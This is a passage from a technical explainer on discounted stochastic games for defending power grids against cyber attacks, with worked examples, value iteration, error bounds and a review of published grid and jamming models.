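An operator with this property is a contraction. If two lists both solved Shapley's equation, T would leave both unchanged, so the distance between them would stay the same. But T shrinks every distance to at most γ times its previous size, so that distance must be zero and there can be only one solution. A solution exists because, when T is applied repeatedly to any starting guess, each change is at most γ times the size of the one before, so the lists converge to a limit that T leaves unchanged. *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, 2012) describes Shapley as combining von Neumann's minimax theorem with Banach's fixed-point theorem, the general form of this contraction argument.

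It remains to show that the solution is the value of the long game and not just a consistent set of numbers. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, gives a short proof. Let the defender use the optimal mixture for the table of whatever state the game is in. Then at every stage t, whatever has happened before and whatever the attacker does,

expected value of [cₜ + γ v(sₜ₊₁)] ≤ v(sₜ).

Multiply this by γᵗ and add up the first T stages. Nearly all the v terms cancel, which leaves

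expected value of [c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹cₜ₌ₜ₋₁] ≤ v(s₀) − γᵀ × expected value of v(s at stage T),

where the last cost on the left is that of stage T − 1. As T grows, the final term vanishes, so the defender's expected total cost is at most v(s₀). The same steps with the inequality reversed show that the attacker can force at least v(s₀). Each side's guarantee meets the other's, so the number is the value and the two stationary policies are in equilibrium.

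The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defender's policy and remembers every earlier stage. It requires both players to know the current state, so that each knows which table to use. It also requires γ to be below 1. Without discounting, T may not shrink distances, and stationary policies may not be enough.

### Solving the two-state game

The example is small enough to solve by hand. Let Δ = v(D) − v(N), the extra cost of being in the disturbed state.

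In N, a successful attack on either link costs 1 now and raises the chance of a disturbance by 0.2, which is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × Δ = 0.18Δ. Since the two links are equally valuable, each side chooses between them with equal probability, and half of the attacks succeed. Adding the cost of continuing after a failed attack gives

v(N) = 0.9 v(N) + 0.09Δ + ½(1 + 0.18Δ), so v(N) = 5 + 1.8Δ.

In D, a successful attack raises the chance of staying there by 0.5, which is worth 0.45Δ. The true losses are therefore a = 10 + 0.45Δ for link A and b = 4 + 0.45Δ for link B. The formula ab/(a + b) from the single-stage game still applies:

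v(D) = 0.9 v(N) + 0.18Δ + (10 + 0.45Δ)(4 + 0.45Δ)/(14 + 0.9Δ).

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes v(N) and leaves

Δ + 0.5 = (10 + 0.45Δ)(4 + 0.45Δ)/(14 + 0.9Δ),

which simplifies to 0.6975Δ² + 8.15Δ − 33 = 0. The positive root is Δ = 3.18. The other root, −14.87, would require probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. Hence v(N) = 10.73 and v(D) = 13.91. Putting these numbers back into the table for D gives the game that the two sides are really playing there:

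| Total cost to the defender, starting in D | Attacker hits A | Attacker hits B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender protects A | 10.23 | 15.66 |
| Defender protects B | 21.66 | 10.23 |

The defender protects A with probability 11.43/(11.43 + 5.43) = 0.678, and the attacker hits A with probability 0.322. When only present losses counted, these probabilities were 0.714 and 0.286. A successful attack on either link also prolongs the disturbance, which adds 0.45Δ, or 1.43, to the loss. This lowers the ratio of A's loss to B's from 2.5 to 2.1, so the defender guards B more often.

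If the defender ignored the future and kept to 0.714, the attacker's best reply would be to hit B in every disturbed stage. The total cost starting from N would then rise only about 5%, from 10.73 to 11.25.

### What the coupling and the randomising are worth

Suppose the payoffs stay the same but attacks no longer affect the next state. The probability of moving from N to D is then always 0.1, and from D to N always 0.8. We can solve each state's table separately, which gives values of 0.5 for N and 2.86 for D, and the discounted total from N is 7.33. The effect of attacks on the next state therefore adds 46% to this total.

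This increase comes almost entirely from the grid being disturbed more often. With both sides at their equilibrium policies, the grid spends 28% of its time in D over a long run with the coupling, compared with 11% without it. The average cost of a disturbed stage barely changes, at 2.88 with the coupling and 2.86 without it. An engineer who counted only the harm done during attacks would measure the stage costs correctly but miss most of the effect.

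Failing to randomise is a much more expensive mistake. If the defender always protects A, the attacker always hits B and succeeds every time. The equations become

v(N) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.7 v(N) + 0.3 v(D)] and v(D) = 4 + 0.9 × [0.3 v(N) + 0.7 v(D)],

and their solution is v(N) = 22.66 and v(D) = 27.34. In the single-stage game, the same habit raised the expected loss by 40%. Here it more than doubles the cost starting from N, because a steady run of successful attacks keeps the grid disturbed half of the time.

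| | Total cost from N | Total cost from D | Share of time in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policies | 10.73 | 13.91 | 28% |
| Attacks do not affect the next state | 7.33 | 9.92 | 11% |
| Defender always protects A | 22.66 | 27.34 | 50% |

The last row also describes an attacker who can see which link is protected before striking. Randomising is as useless against this attacker as it is in the single-stage game. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) credits Shapley with the general rule that if only one player has a choice in each state, both have optimal policies that never randomise. Keeping the choice secret is therefore worth 11.93 to this defender, which is more than the value of the game.

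### The linear program for one state

With more than two links, the simple formula for the mixture no longer works, and some actions may never be worth using. A linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, handles all such cases. Suppose that the values v(s′) are known, so that every entry Q(s, a, d) is just a number. The defender then chooses a probability π(d) for each action d, and a number z, so as to

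minimise z

subject to z ≥ Σ π(d) Q(s, a, d) for every attack a,

with Σ π(d) = 1 and every π(d) ≥ 0.

Both sums run over the defender's actions. Each constraint says that one particular attack costs no more than z on average. The smallest possible z is then the lowest cost that the defender can guarantee, which is the value of the table. In state D, with p for the probability of protecting A, there are two such constraints:

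z ≥ 10.23p + 21.66(1 − p) and z ≥ 15.66p + 10.23(1 − p).

At p = 0.678 both right-hand sides equal 13.91. Moving p either way would raise one of them.

The attacker has a matching program, which maximises z subject to z being no larger than the expected cost against any defence. The two programs have the same optimal z, by the minimax theorem. In the earlier example with 12 links and a budget of two on each side, the defender's program has 80 unknowns (79 probabilities and z) and 79 constraints of the first kind. Standard software solves a program of that size almost instantly, but each state needs its own program.

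### Value iteration

The linear program assumes that the values of the next states are known, which at the start they are not. Value iteration gets round this by guessing them and improving the guess. The algorithm that Guo and colleagues use for their grid model follows directly from Shapley's proof:

1. Set v(s) = 0 for every state.
2. Use the current v to calculate Q(s, a, d) for every state and pair of actions.
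3. Solve the linear program in each state and make its optimal z the new v(s).
4. Go back to step 2 until the values hardly change, then take the policies from the final tables.

Guo and colleagues solve the attacker's program in every round and the defender's only once, at the end. Either program gives the value, so this saves computation without changing the result. The table entries grow when future costs are included. In the five-bus test system, a successful attack on the undefended sensors of one line costs $800 if only immediate costs are counted. With γ = 0.3, that entry converges to about $1,475.

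For the two-state example, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | v(N) | v(D) | Probability of protecting A in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.86 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 4.35 | 0.686 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 5.40 | 0.680 |
| 10 | 6.68 | 9.86 | 0.678 |
| 50 | 10.67 | 13.85 | 0.678 |
| Limit | 10.73 | 13.91 | 0.678 |

The policy is correct to three decimals long before the values are. The mixture in D depends only on the difference between v(D) and v(N), which settles within a few rounds, while both values keep rising together for dozens more. An operator who needs only the policy could stop early in this example, but the same is not guaranteed in other games.

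Because the first guess was zero, the row for round k gives the value of a game that stops after k stages, and its last column gives the defender's best mixture in D with k stages left. So if both sides know when the game will end, the optimal policy is Markov but not stationary. In D, the defender guards A with probability 0.680 with three stages left, 0.686 with two and 0.714 in the last. The optimal policy can be stationary in the endless game because the situation looks the same from every stage.

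### How large is the error?

The contraction property limits how far round k can be from the true values. If v₀ is the first guess and v₁ the result of the first round, then in every state

|vₖ(s) − v(s)| ≤ γᵏ/(1 − γ) × max over s of |v₁(s) − v₀(s)|.

Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, obtains a bound of this kind by summing a geometric series, since each round changes the values by at most γ times as much as the one before. In the example, the first round changes v(D) by 2.86, so the error after k rounds is at most 28.6 × 0.9ᵏ. This guarantees an error below 0.01 after 76 rounds. The actual error falls below 0.01 after 67 rounds, so the bound is only slightly loose here.

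A program usually stops when the latest change in the values is small enough. The same reasoning shows that the remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times that change. This factor is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9, a program that stops when the values change by less than 0.01 may therefore still be wrong by up to 0.09. In the two-state game, the error is about nine times the latest change.

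Errors in the policy matter more to an operator than errors in the values. Sorin shows that the total loss from small mistakes in each state is bounded. If the defender's mixture in every state is at most ε worse than the best one, measured in the table with the true values, the total cost is at most ε/(1 − γ) above the value of the game. For example, the policy of the defender who ignored the future is optimal in N and 0.20 worse than the best mixture in D, so the bound allows a total loss of up to 2.0. The actual loss is smaller, 0.82 starting from D and 0.52 starting from N, because the grid is not always disturbed.

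If the program's values are within ε of the true values, a defender who plays the mixtures from the resulting tables loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The error enters once when the defender chooses the mixture and again when the true values replace the computed ones. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01 in the values, the defender loses at most 0.18 over the whole game, less than 2% of v(N).

### Why the exact value is not a fraction

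Every number in the two-state example is a simple decimal, and yet the exact value is

v(N) = (2√63397 − 171)/31 ≈ 10.728.

v(N) is irrational because 63,397 is not a perfect square, so no finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions on the data can produce it. By contrast, if the entries of an ordinary table game are fractions, its linear program always has a solution in fractions, such as the 20/7 in the A/B game.

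Vrieze explains the source of the difference in *Stochastic Games, Practical Motivation and the Orderfield Property for Special Classes*. A single program for all states would have both the values and the probabilities as unknowns. The value of continuing would then contain products of unknowns, such as π(d) × v(s′), which would make the program nonlinear. Vrieze gives another two-state game, with whole-number payoffs, whose value is √8/5.

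The value of a game can be more complicated than a square root. Hansen, Koucký and colleagues measure this by the value's algebraic degree, the lowest degree of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that has the value as a root. Fractions have degree 1, and irrational square roots have degree 2. They show that for any number of states N and of actions m per player, some game has a value of degree mᴺ⁻¹. With two actions per player and ten states, the degree can be 512. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games over the Field of Real Algebraic Numbers* (2019) gives a finite procedure for constructing polynomials that have the values among their roots, and for checking whether a given game's values are fractions.

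The products disappear if only one player's actions affect the next state. Vrieze calls these single-controller games and shows that one linear program solves them exactly. In his example, an inspector travels between sites, and the state is the inspector's present location. A grid game in which neither player affects the next state is simpler still, and without the coupling the value of the two-state game is a fraction, 4670/637. But in the games that matter for grid defence, the attack and the defence jointly determine the next state, so this shortcut is not available.

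This is hardly a practical obstacle for an operator. After 100 rounds of value iteration, v(N) is correct to within about 0.0003, while the chance that a lost link prolongs a disturbance may be uncertain by a factor of two. Vrieze agrees that approximation is harmless in discounted games, since small errors in the policy change the cost only slightly.

The discount factor γ affects the value much more than the policy. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles v(N), to 22.3, because later stages count for more. The probability of protecting A in D falls only from 0.678 to 0.676. Two managers who disagree about how much the future matters would therefore report very different values of v(N) but recommend nearly the same defence.

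*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) studies players who know their discounting only approximately and want a single policy that does nearly as well as possible for every plausible form of discounting. Such a policy always exists in a finite zero-sum game, but it may have to depend on the history, because a player who has done well by one standard may need to adjust to do well by another. The exceptions, where the policy need not depend on the history, include games in which play keeps returning to every state whatever the players do. The two-state game is one of these, since each state can always follow the other. A grid game with a permanent blackout or a destroyed substation would not meet this condition.

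### When the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

All of this depends on the operator and the attacker having exactly opposite interests, so it does not cover blackmailers or attackers with expenses. Even if the attacker gains exactly what the operator loses at each stage, their discounted totals are not opposites if the attacker discounts the future more heavily.

Fink's model covers these cases. It has any number of players, each with a separate cost for every state and combination of actions, and each with a separate discount factor. A set of stationary policies is again an equilibrium if no player gains by changing alone. In symbols, let γₕ be player h's discount factor and vₕ(s) his expected total cost from state s. Then for every player and every state,

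vₕ(s) = min over h's own mixtures of the expected value of [cₕ + γₕ vₕ(s′)],

with the other players' mixtures held fixed, and player h's own equilibrium mixture has to attain the minimum. Later writers often call this a Markov perfect equilibrium. For two players with opposite costs and the same discount factor, it is the equilibrium that Shapley found.

Fink proved that at least one such equilibrium always exists. If everyone else's policy is fixed, the only uncertainty a player faces is random, and the contraction argument gives a single best achievable cost for each state. Several policies may achieve that cost, in which case any mixture of them does too. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is a combination of policies in which each player's policy is a best reply to the others. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one such combination, and it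 doesn't provide a method like value iteration for finding one.

A Markov game often has several equilibria. Hansen and Nie point out that the equilibria of a one-shot game are also equilibria of the one-state Markov game in which the players repeat it forever. For example, suppose two neighbouring grid operators share a radio link and each chooses channel 1 or channel 2 at every stage. If both choose channel 1, each loses 1. If both choose channel 2, which is slower, each loses 2. If they choose differently, the link fails and each loses 10. Always using channel 1 is an equilibrium, and so is always using channel 2. With γ = 0.9, each operator's total loss is 10 in the first equilibrium and 20 in the second. In a third equilibrium, each operator picks channel 1 with probability 8/17 at every stage, and the total loss is 57.6. The game therefore has no single value, and its equilibrium policies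 cannot be combined freely. If one operator follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both lose 10 at every stage. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, any optimal policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal policy of the other.

Finding even one equilibrium can be hard. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, prove that approximating one is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but no known method is fast on every large case, and a PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. They also cite work by Zinkevich and colleagues showing that value iteration methods in general fail to find stationary equilibria when the players' interests are not opposed. Hansen and Nie prove that finding an exact equilibrium for two players is PPAD-complete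 even when they take turns, so that only one of them has a choice in each state. They describe an example in which each player controls one state with two actions, and the only stationary equilibrium requires randomising, whereas fixed choices would be enough if the game were zero-sum.

For a defender, there is a more basic reason to be careful with these equilibria. Return to the single-stage A/B game and suppose that hitting link A costs the attacker 2 in effort, whether or not it succeeds, while hitting B costs nothing. The operator's losses are the same as before. In equilibrium the defender's mixture has to make the attacker indifferent between the links:

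10(1 − p) − 2 = 4p, so p = 4/7.

The defender now protects A only 57% of the time, because the attacker's expense is expected to discourage attacks on it. The attacker's mixture is the same as in the zero-sum game, because it has to make the defender indifferent and the defender's losses have not changed. The defender's expected loss in equilibrium is therefore 2.86, as before. But if the estimate of the attacker's expenses is wrong and he attacks A every time, the expected loss rises to 10 × 3/7, or 4.29. The maximin policy, which protects A with probability 5/7, keeps the expected loss to 2.86 whatever the attacker's expenses are.

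## What have the solved models of transmission grids found?

Ma and colleagues solved their zero-sum, discounted game on three small test systems with 5, 9 and 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers' loads connect. Engineers use standard test systems so that they can compare methods on the same grid. Repeated attacks on transmission networks in Colombia and Yemen led Ma and colleagues to model a continuing conflict. Attacks on Yemen's transmission lines in 2014 soon blacked out the whole country, according to *Cascading Failure Attacks in the Power System* (Liao, Salinas and colleagues, 2017).

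Ma and colleagues used the test systems to compare the Markov game with static games and to measure how much the defender gains when the attacker has false information.

### What the defender gains from a misinformed attacker

A maximin policy limits the defender's average loss whatever the attacker believes, but misinformation can reduce that loss further if the defender changes policy to exploit the false belief. In the A/B game, the defender loses 10 if link A fails and 4 if link B fails. Suppose the defender has led the attacker to think that both losses are 10. The attacker then hits each link half the time. A defender who keeps to the maximin mixture still loses 2.86 on average, while one who always guards A loses only 4 × ½ = 2, or 30% less.

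The deception is risky because the loss rises to 4 if the attacker sees through it and always hits B. An attacker who watches the results of earlier attacks may well correct a false belief, so the deception is probably harder to keep up in a long game than in a single exchange.

In larger games, misinforming the attacker can help a defender who takes no such risk. Some attacks do less damage than the value of the game even when undefended, so a well-informed attacker avoids them. If false information leads the attacker to choose one, the defender gains without changing policy. The five-bus grid below has such an attack.

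### A five-bus grid with twelve sensors

Guo and colleagues give enough numbers for a reader to reproduce their solution by hand. Their test system is a five-bus model named after PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States. It has six transmission lines, each with two cyber nodes. In each one-hour stage, the attacker can falsify the data from one pair of nodes, and the defender can protect or restore one pair. An attack on an unprotected pair always succeeds (μ = 1), and a defence works half the time (λ = 0.5).

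Losing a line raises the cost of electricity because more expensive power plants have to replace the power that the line carried. Guo and colleagues calculated the lowest cost of running the grid with all six lines and with each line missing in turn. The extra cost ranges from $600 an hour for line 3 to $1,200 an hour for line 4.

A corrupt pair again trips its own line with probability 0.5 and each other line with probability 0.1. Line 1 costs $700 an hour and the other five lines $4,500 together, so a successful attack on pair 1 has an expected cost of

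0.5 × 700 + 0.1 × 4,500 = $800.

This is the first unprotected entry in the paper's table for a game with no future stages. The same calculation gives $1,000 for an attack on pair 4 and $760 for pair 3. Line 4 is worth twice as much as line 3, but attacking it is only 32% more costly because much of the damage from any attack falls on the other lines.

Let Kᵢ be the cost of an attack on pair i when nobody protects it, and pᵢ the probability that the defender protects it. A defence halves the expected damage, so the attack costs Kᵢ(1 − pᵢ/2) on average. At equilibrium, this must equal the value V for every pair that the attacker is willing to hit, which gives

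pᵢ = 2(1 − V/Kᵢ).

Suppose that the attacker uses every pair except the third. The five probabilities have to add up to 1, so

V = 4.5 / (1/800 + 1/920 + 1/1,000 + 1/840 + 1/880) = $794.5.

An attack on pair 3 costs at most $760, which is less than V, so the attacker has no reason to hit it and the defender has no reason to protect it. The probabilities match those Guo and colleagues report. The last column of the table includes future payoffs, discounted by γ = 0.3.

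| Line | Cost of losing it for an hour | Cost of an attack on its unprotected pair | Attack probability, γ = 0 | Defence probability, γ = 0 | Defence probability, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700 | $800 | 0.221 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $920 | 0.192 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 3 | $600 | $760 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $1,200 | $1,000 | 0.177 | 0.411 | 0.371 |
| 5 | $800 | $840 | 0.210 | 0.108 | 0.122 |
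| 6 | $900 | $880 | 0.201 | 0.194 | 0.203 |

As in the A/B game, the attacker prefers poorly defended targets. He hits pair 1 most often because the defender almost never protects it, even though it is the least damaging of the five. If false information sends him to pair 3, he does $760 of damage instead of $794.5, a reduction of about 4% at no risk to the defender.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the defence is effective, but they do not compare its cost with that of any other policy, which can be done from their table. With no defence, the attacker hits pair 4 and the expected cost is $1,000. If the defender always protects pair 4, the attacker moves to pair 2 and the expected cost is $920. The equilibrium policy lowers it to $794.5, so the best use of one defence per hour prevents about a fifth of the expected damage.

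### Why looking ahead changes little here

With γ = 0.3, the entries for unprotected pairs rise to between $1,426 and $1,690, and those for protected pairs to between $932 and $1,064. Guo and colleagues print this table but show its equilibrium only as a bar chart. It can be found in the same way as before. If Uᵢ is the unprotected entry and Dᵢ the protected one, then

Uᵢ − pᵢ(Uᵢ − Dᵢ) = V

for every pair that the attacker uses. The probabilities add up to 1 when V is about $1,458, and they are the ones in the last column above. The defence of pair 4 falls from 41% to 37%, the defence of pair 2 stays the same, and pair 3 still gets none.

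An operator who ignored the future in this state would lose very little. If he used the static mixture for one stage and the equilibrium policy from then on, the attacker's best reply would be to hit pair 1, and the expected total would be $1,468, less than 1% above the value.

The effect is so small because losing any pair leaves the operator with much the same problem an hour later. An attack on an unprotected pair 1 always succeeds, so its table entry of $1,475 is the immediate $800 plus 0.3 times the expected future cost once that pair is down. This future cost must therefore be about $2,250, compared with $1,458 when all the pairs work. The same calculation gives between $2,219 and $2,331 for the other pairs. Looking ahead therefore adds nearly the same amount, between $666 and $699, to the cost of every attack, and the choice between pairs hardly changes. The defence spreads out slightly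 because the differences between pairs become smaller relative to the total. With γ = 0.6, the share of pair 4 falls further, to about 32%.

### After a pair has gone down

Guo and colleagues write that the players' policies "change a lot" with γ. Looking ahead matters more once a pair is down, because the operator then has to choose between repairing it and protecting the others.

Suppose pair 1 is down and neither player looks ahead. Repairing it works half the time and saves $400 on average, provided the attacker hits something else. Protecting pair 4 saves $500, but only if the attacker hits pair 4. If the operator always repaired, the attacker would always hit pair 4, and protecting it would be better than repairing. At equilibrium, the operator repairs pair 1 with probability 0.84 and protects pair 4 with probability 0.16. The attacker hits pair 4 with probability 0.8 and pair 2 with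 probability 0.2. Solving the whole game with the same parameters gives the policies for higher values of γ.

| Pair 1 is down | γ = 0 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator repairs pair 1 | 84% | 90% | 94% |
| Operator protects pair 4 | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| Attacker hits pair 4 | 80% | 84% | 89% |
| Attacker hits pair 2 | 20% | 16% | 11% |

The chance that the operator leaves pair 1 broken to protect pair 4 falls by almost two-thirds as γ rises from 0 to 0.6. This fits Guo and colleagues' explanation that the operator can restore damaged nodes elsewhere while the attacker concentrates on one line.

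Even so, the present state affects the defence far more than γ does. When future losses are ignored (γ = 0), pair 1 gets 1.4% of the operator's attention if it is working and 84% if it is down. In this model, an operator who knows which devices are corrupt and plans only for the next hour therefore does most of what the equilibrium policy requires.

Both players in the model see the state, so the operator knows which nodes are sending false data. A real operator who knew this could ignore those nodes, and the false disconnections would stop. In the model, however, the control centre keeps acting on the false data until someone restores the pair.

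### Repairs that cannot keep up

Because nodes in the five-bus game recover only when the defender picks them, the operator can fall behind on repairs, which a discounted value hardly reveals. Suppose that the attacker hits a working pair in every stage. The defender has three options:

- Protect the pair that the attacker hits. It survives half the time, and otherwise the number of working pairs falls by one.
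- Protect a different working pair. The number falls by one for certain.
- Repair a failed pair. The attack takes one pair away, and the repair returns one half the time.

The number of working pairs therefore never rises as long as at least one pair works, and each hour it falls with probability at least one half. Starting with six working pairs, the grid is down to one within ten hours on average, whatever the defender does. From then on there is never more than one working pair, and the expected cost is at least $4,200 an hour. By comparison, the whole discounted game has a value of $1,458 when γ = 0.3. All the hours after the first then count for only 43% as much as the first, so the collapse has almost no visible effect on that value.

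The costs also become unreliable as more pairs fail, because Guo and colleagues calculated them by removing one line at a time and then added them up for cases where several lines are out. With all six pairs corrupt, every line is disconnected and the model gives a cost of $5,200 an hour. But the five buses would then be cut off from one another and customers would depend on the generation at their own bus, so the harm would include blackouts as well as higher fuel bills.

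In Sanjab and Saad's single-stage game, from which Guo and colleagues took their setting, every node has a one-in-twelve chance of sending corrupt data without being attacked, so the operator expects to lose between $38,590 and $41,490 even after protecting the right pair. Guo and colleagues leave out these accidental failures when they add further stages, although the failures would matter more in a longer game because they could build up while the operator deals with attacks.

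The defender's policy also depends heavily on the line costs. Sanjab and Saad use the same five-bus system, pairs and interdependence matrix as the later paper, but they assume that a disconnected line stays out for 12 hours and costs $80,000 to bring back. Line 3 is then the most expensive to lose, at $131,220, and the defender protects it with probability 0.31, more than any other line. In the later paper, line 3 is the cheapest to lose and the defender never protects it.

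The longer outage cannot explain this reversal. It multiplies every line's extra generation cost by the same 12 hours, and every line has the same repair bill, so the ranking should not change. Both papers report calculating the costs from the cheapest way to run the grid, and Guo and colleagues do not explain why their ranking is different. Both solutions are mathematically sound, but they would give an operator opposite answers about whether to protect line 3.

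### Load shedding and attacks on several elements

When a grid cannot supply everyone, its operator sheds load, meaning it disconnects some customers to prevent a wider collapse. *Stochastic Games for Power Grid Protection Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Wei, Sarwat and Saad, 2018) uses load shedding to measure the damage from attacks on several parts of the grid at once. The attacker and the defender each divide a limited budget among the critical elements, and both learn their equilibrium policies by playing the game repeatedly. The same group's *Risk Assessment of Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks Against Power Grids* (2016) used a stochastic game to estimate risk. Such a game can provide this estimate because its solution includes the probability that an attack on each element succeeds.

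Unlike the cost of more expensive generation in the five-bus game, the load shed when several lines are lost is not simply the sum of the load shed when each is lost alone. Suppose two parallel lines supply a town that needs 100 megawatts, and either line can carry all of it. Losing either line alone sheds no load, so adding the two single losses gives zero, but losing both lines sheds all 100 megawatts.

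The two-line town also shows how badly a static game can go wrong. Suppose the attacker hits one line per hour, with μ = 1, λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 as before, and every successful attack puts a line out. When both lines work, no single attack can shed any load, so a one-stage game has a value of zero and gives the operator no reason to protect either line. In the Markov game, the expected discounted loss from the same state is about 18.8 megawatt-hours, because a second attack can shed load once the first has succeeded. The expected loss rises to 77 once one line is out. An operator who relied on the static game and left both lines unprotected at the start would expect to lose 23.2, almost a quarter more than necessary.

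How much an operator gains from looking ahead therefore depends on the grid. In the five-bus game, each loss does about the same damage regardless of earlier losses, so the static policy is nearly good enough. Where one line backs up another, preventing the first loss can matter most, even if that loss seems harmless.

### Cascades started by an attack

Liao and colleagues add the physical chain reaction that is missing from the five-bus game. In their zero-sum game, the attacker takes out a limited number of transmission lines, physically or digitally, and the operator reinforces or repairs a limited number. The cost depends on how much load the operator has to shed and how important that load is.

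A successful attack exposes hidden failures, which are faults in protective relays that go unnoticed until something else goes wrong. When a line trips, relays may mistakenly disconnect any line connected to it. Each connected line trips with a small constant probability p if its load is within its rated capacity. Above that capacity, the probability rises linearly, reaching 1 at 140%. If p is 0.02, for example, a line at 120% of its capacity trips with probability 0.51. Each newly tripped line puts the lines connected to it at the same risk, until no more trip. The operator then finds the best way to run what is left of the grid.

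One attack can therefore lead to very different outcomes. H, the transition law for the power system, is meant to describe this kind of physical uncertainty, which makes the value of protecting a line depend on how heavily loaded its neighbours are. The cascade in the model begins with a successful attack, although Liao and colleagues note that a natural disaster can expose the same hidden failures. In their model, failures spread only between connected lines. A line further away can trip only if the lines in between trip first, so the model could miss the distant failures that Korkali and colleagues describe.

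Liao and colleagues prove that their learning method converges to an equilibrium, and report that it did much better in simulations than the benchmark algorithms. These results are evidence that the method can solve the game, but they do not show whether the game resembles a real conflict, because the simulations use the same assumptions as the game.

### Small grids and assumed probabilities

These findings come from computer models, mostly of very small grids. *Defending smart electrical power grids against cyberattacks with deep Q-learning* calls a 30-bus system relatively large and notes that earlier learning methods worked only for small systems. Korkali and colleagues' model of the Polish grid, which did not use a game, is about 80 times as large as the 30-bus system.

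The probabilities of success are mostly assumptions too. Guo and colleagues set μ and λ without citing data. Sanjab and Saad assume that every attack on an unprotected node succeeds and that every defence works. An operator might get a failure rate for ordinary equipment from maintenance records, but it is much harder to estimate how often a defence would stop a capable attacker who has not yet tried.

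The five-bus game shows how much such a guess can matter. If a defence works 80% of the time instead of 50%, and neither player looks ahead, the value falls from $794.5 to $745. The best policy then protects pair 4 less often, 32% of the time instead of 41%, and gives a little protection to pair 3, which had none before. Raising γ from 0 to 0.6 changes the protection of pair 4 by about as much. If the operator keeps the policy calculated for λ = 0.5, the attacker can hit pair 1 and cause an expected loss of $791, about 6% more than necessary. Ignoring the future in the game with γ = 0.3 raised the expected loss by less than 1%. For this grid, an operator would do better to find out how well the defences work than to calculate further ahead.

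## How do blocked or falsified messages damage estimation and control?

The five-bus game assumes that a corrupt pair of sensors trips its line half the time. In a real control system, the damage builds up in steps. A message goes missing or carries a false value, the control centre's estimate of the grid's state becomes less accurate, and a controller then makes the wrong adjustment. Control engineers have modelled these steps as games, usually for a single sensor or control loop.

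### How the error grows when messages stop

Take one quantity x, such as the deviation of the grid's frequency from its proper value. From one stage to the next it changes according to

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + wₖ,

where A determines how much of a deviation carries over and w is random noise with variance Q. If A is greater than 1, a deviation grows when nobody corrects it. A sensor measures x imperfectly, computes a best estimate with a Kalman filter (the standard way to combine noisy measurements with a model), and sends it to an estimator at the control centre.

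Let P be the expected squared error of the control centre's estimate. P and Q follow the usual notation in control engineering and are unrelated to the transition law and table entries in the earlier sections. When a message arrives, P falls back to P̄, the error of the sensor's own estimate. When a message fails to arrive, the estimator can only multiply its last estimate by A, and the error becomes A²P + Q. If the centre estimates several quantities at once, P is a covariance matrix and the formula is APA′ + Q.

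Li, Quevedo and colleagues (2016), in *SINR-Based DoS Attack on Remote State Estimation*, use an example with A = 1.2, Q = 0.8 and P̄ = 0.9245. Each lost message turns P into 1.44P + 0.8, so after k losses in a row the error is

Pₖ = 2.743 × 1.44ᵏ − 1.818.

The first lost message more than doubles the error, from 0.92 to 2.13, and ten losses in a row raise it to 103. The error depends only on the number of stages since the last message arrived, so that number can serve as the state of a Markov game. It rises by one when a message is lost and drops to zero when one arrives.

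If messages fail with a constant probability ℓ, the long-run average error E satisfies E = (1 − ℓ)P̄ + ℓ(1.44E + 0.8). A loss rate of 10% raises the average error by only 15%, to 1.07. The error reaches 3.08 at a 50% loss rate, 6.25 at 60%, and 13.2 at 65%. Above 1/1.44, or about 69%, the average has no finite value. The same increase in jamming therefore does far more harm on a link that is already poor.

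The effect of lost messages on the error depends on A. If A = 1, each lost message adds only Q to the error. If A is below 1, the error never exceeds the larger of its starting value and Q/(1 − A²), even if no message ever arrives again. Blocking can make the error grow without limit only if the physical process would drift away on its own.

### From a wrong estimate to disconnected customers

An estimation error does no harm until someone acts on the estimate. Suppose that a controller can add any correction to x without penalty. Its best choice is to cancel the deviation it predicts, which is A times the estimate. The deviation left in the grid is then A times the estimation error plus new noise, and its variance is A²P + Q.

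To express this as a risk of load shedding, let one unit of x stand for 0.1 Hz. In the scheme used in *Security Games and Risk Minimization for Automatic Generation Control in Smart Grid* (Law, Alpcan and colleagues, 2012), relays start to disconnect customers when the frequency falls more than 0.35 Hz below its nominal value. With normally distributed noise, Li and colleagues' parameters give the following figures.

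| Messages lost in a row | Expected squared error | Standard deviation of frequency at the next stage | Chance of load shedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.15 Hz | 0.8% |
| 1 | 2.13 | 0.20 Hz | 3.8% |
| 2 | 3.87 | 0.25 Hz | 8.3% |
| 3 | 6.37 | 0.32 Hz | 13% |
| 4 | 9.97 | 0.39 Hz | 18% |

The scale is invented, and no grid's frequency behaves like a process with A = 1.2. But a calculation of this kind could supply the entries of H, the power system's transition law, whose values the transmission-level models assume. The chance of load shedding cannot exceed 50% in this example, because half of all deviations are upward, whereas the squared error has no upper limit.

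In real systems, control corrections take effort, and an attacker may be able to disturb the physical process as well as jam the link. *Cross-Layer Coordinated Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Xiong and Zhu, 2020) solves a zero-sum game that includes both. Each side's best physical action is a fixed multiple of the current estimate, and both sides can calculate these multiples in advance, regardless of the jamming. Jamming affects the objective function through a separate term, P times a coefficient φ.

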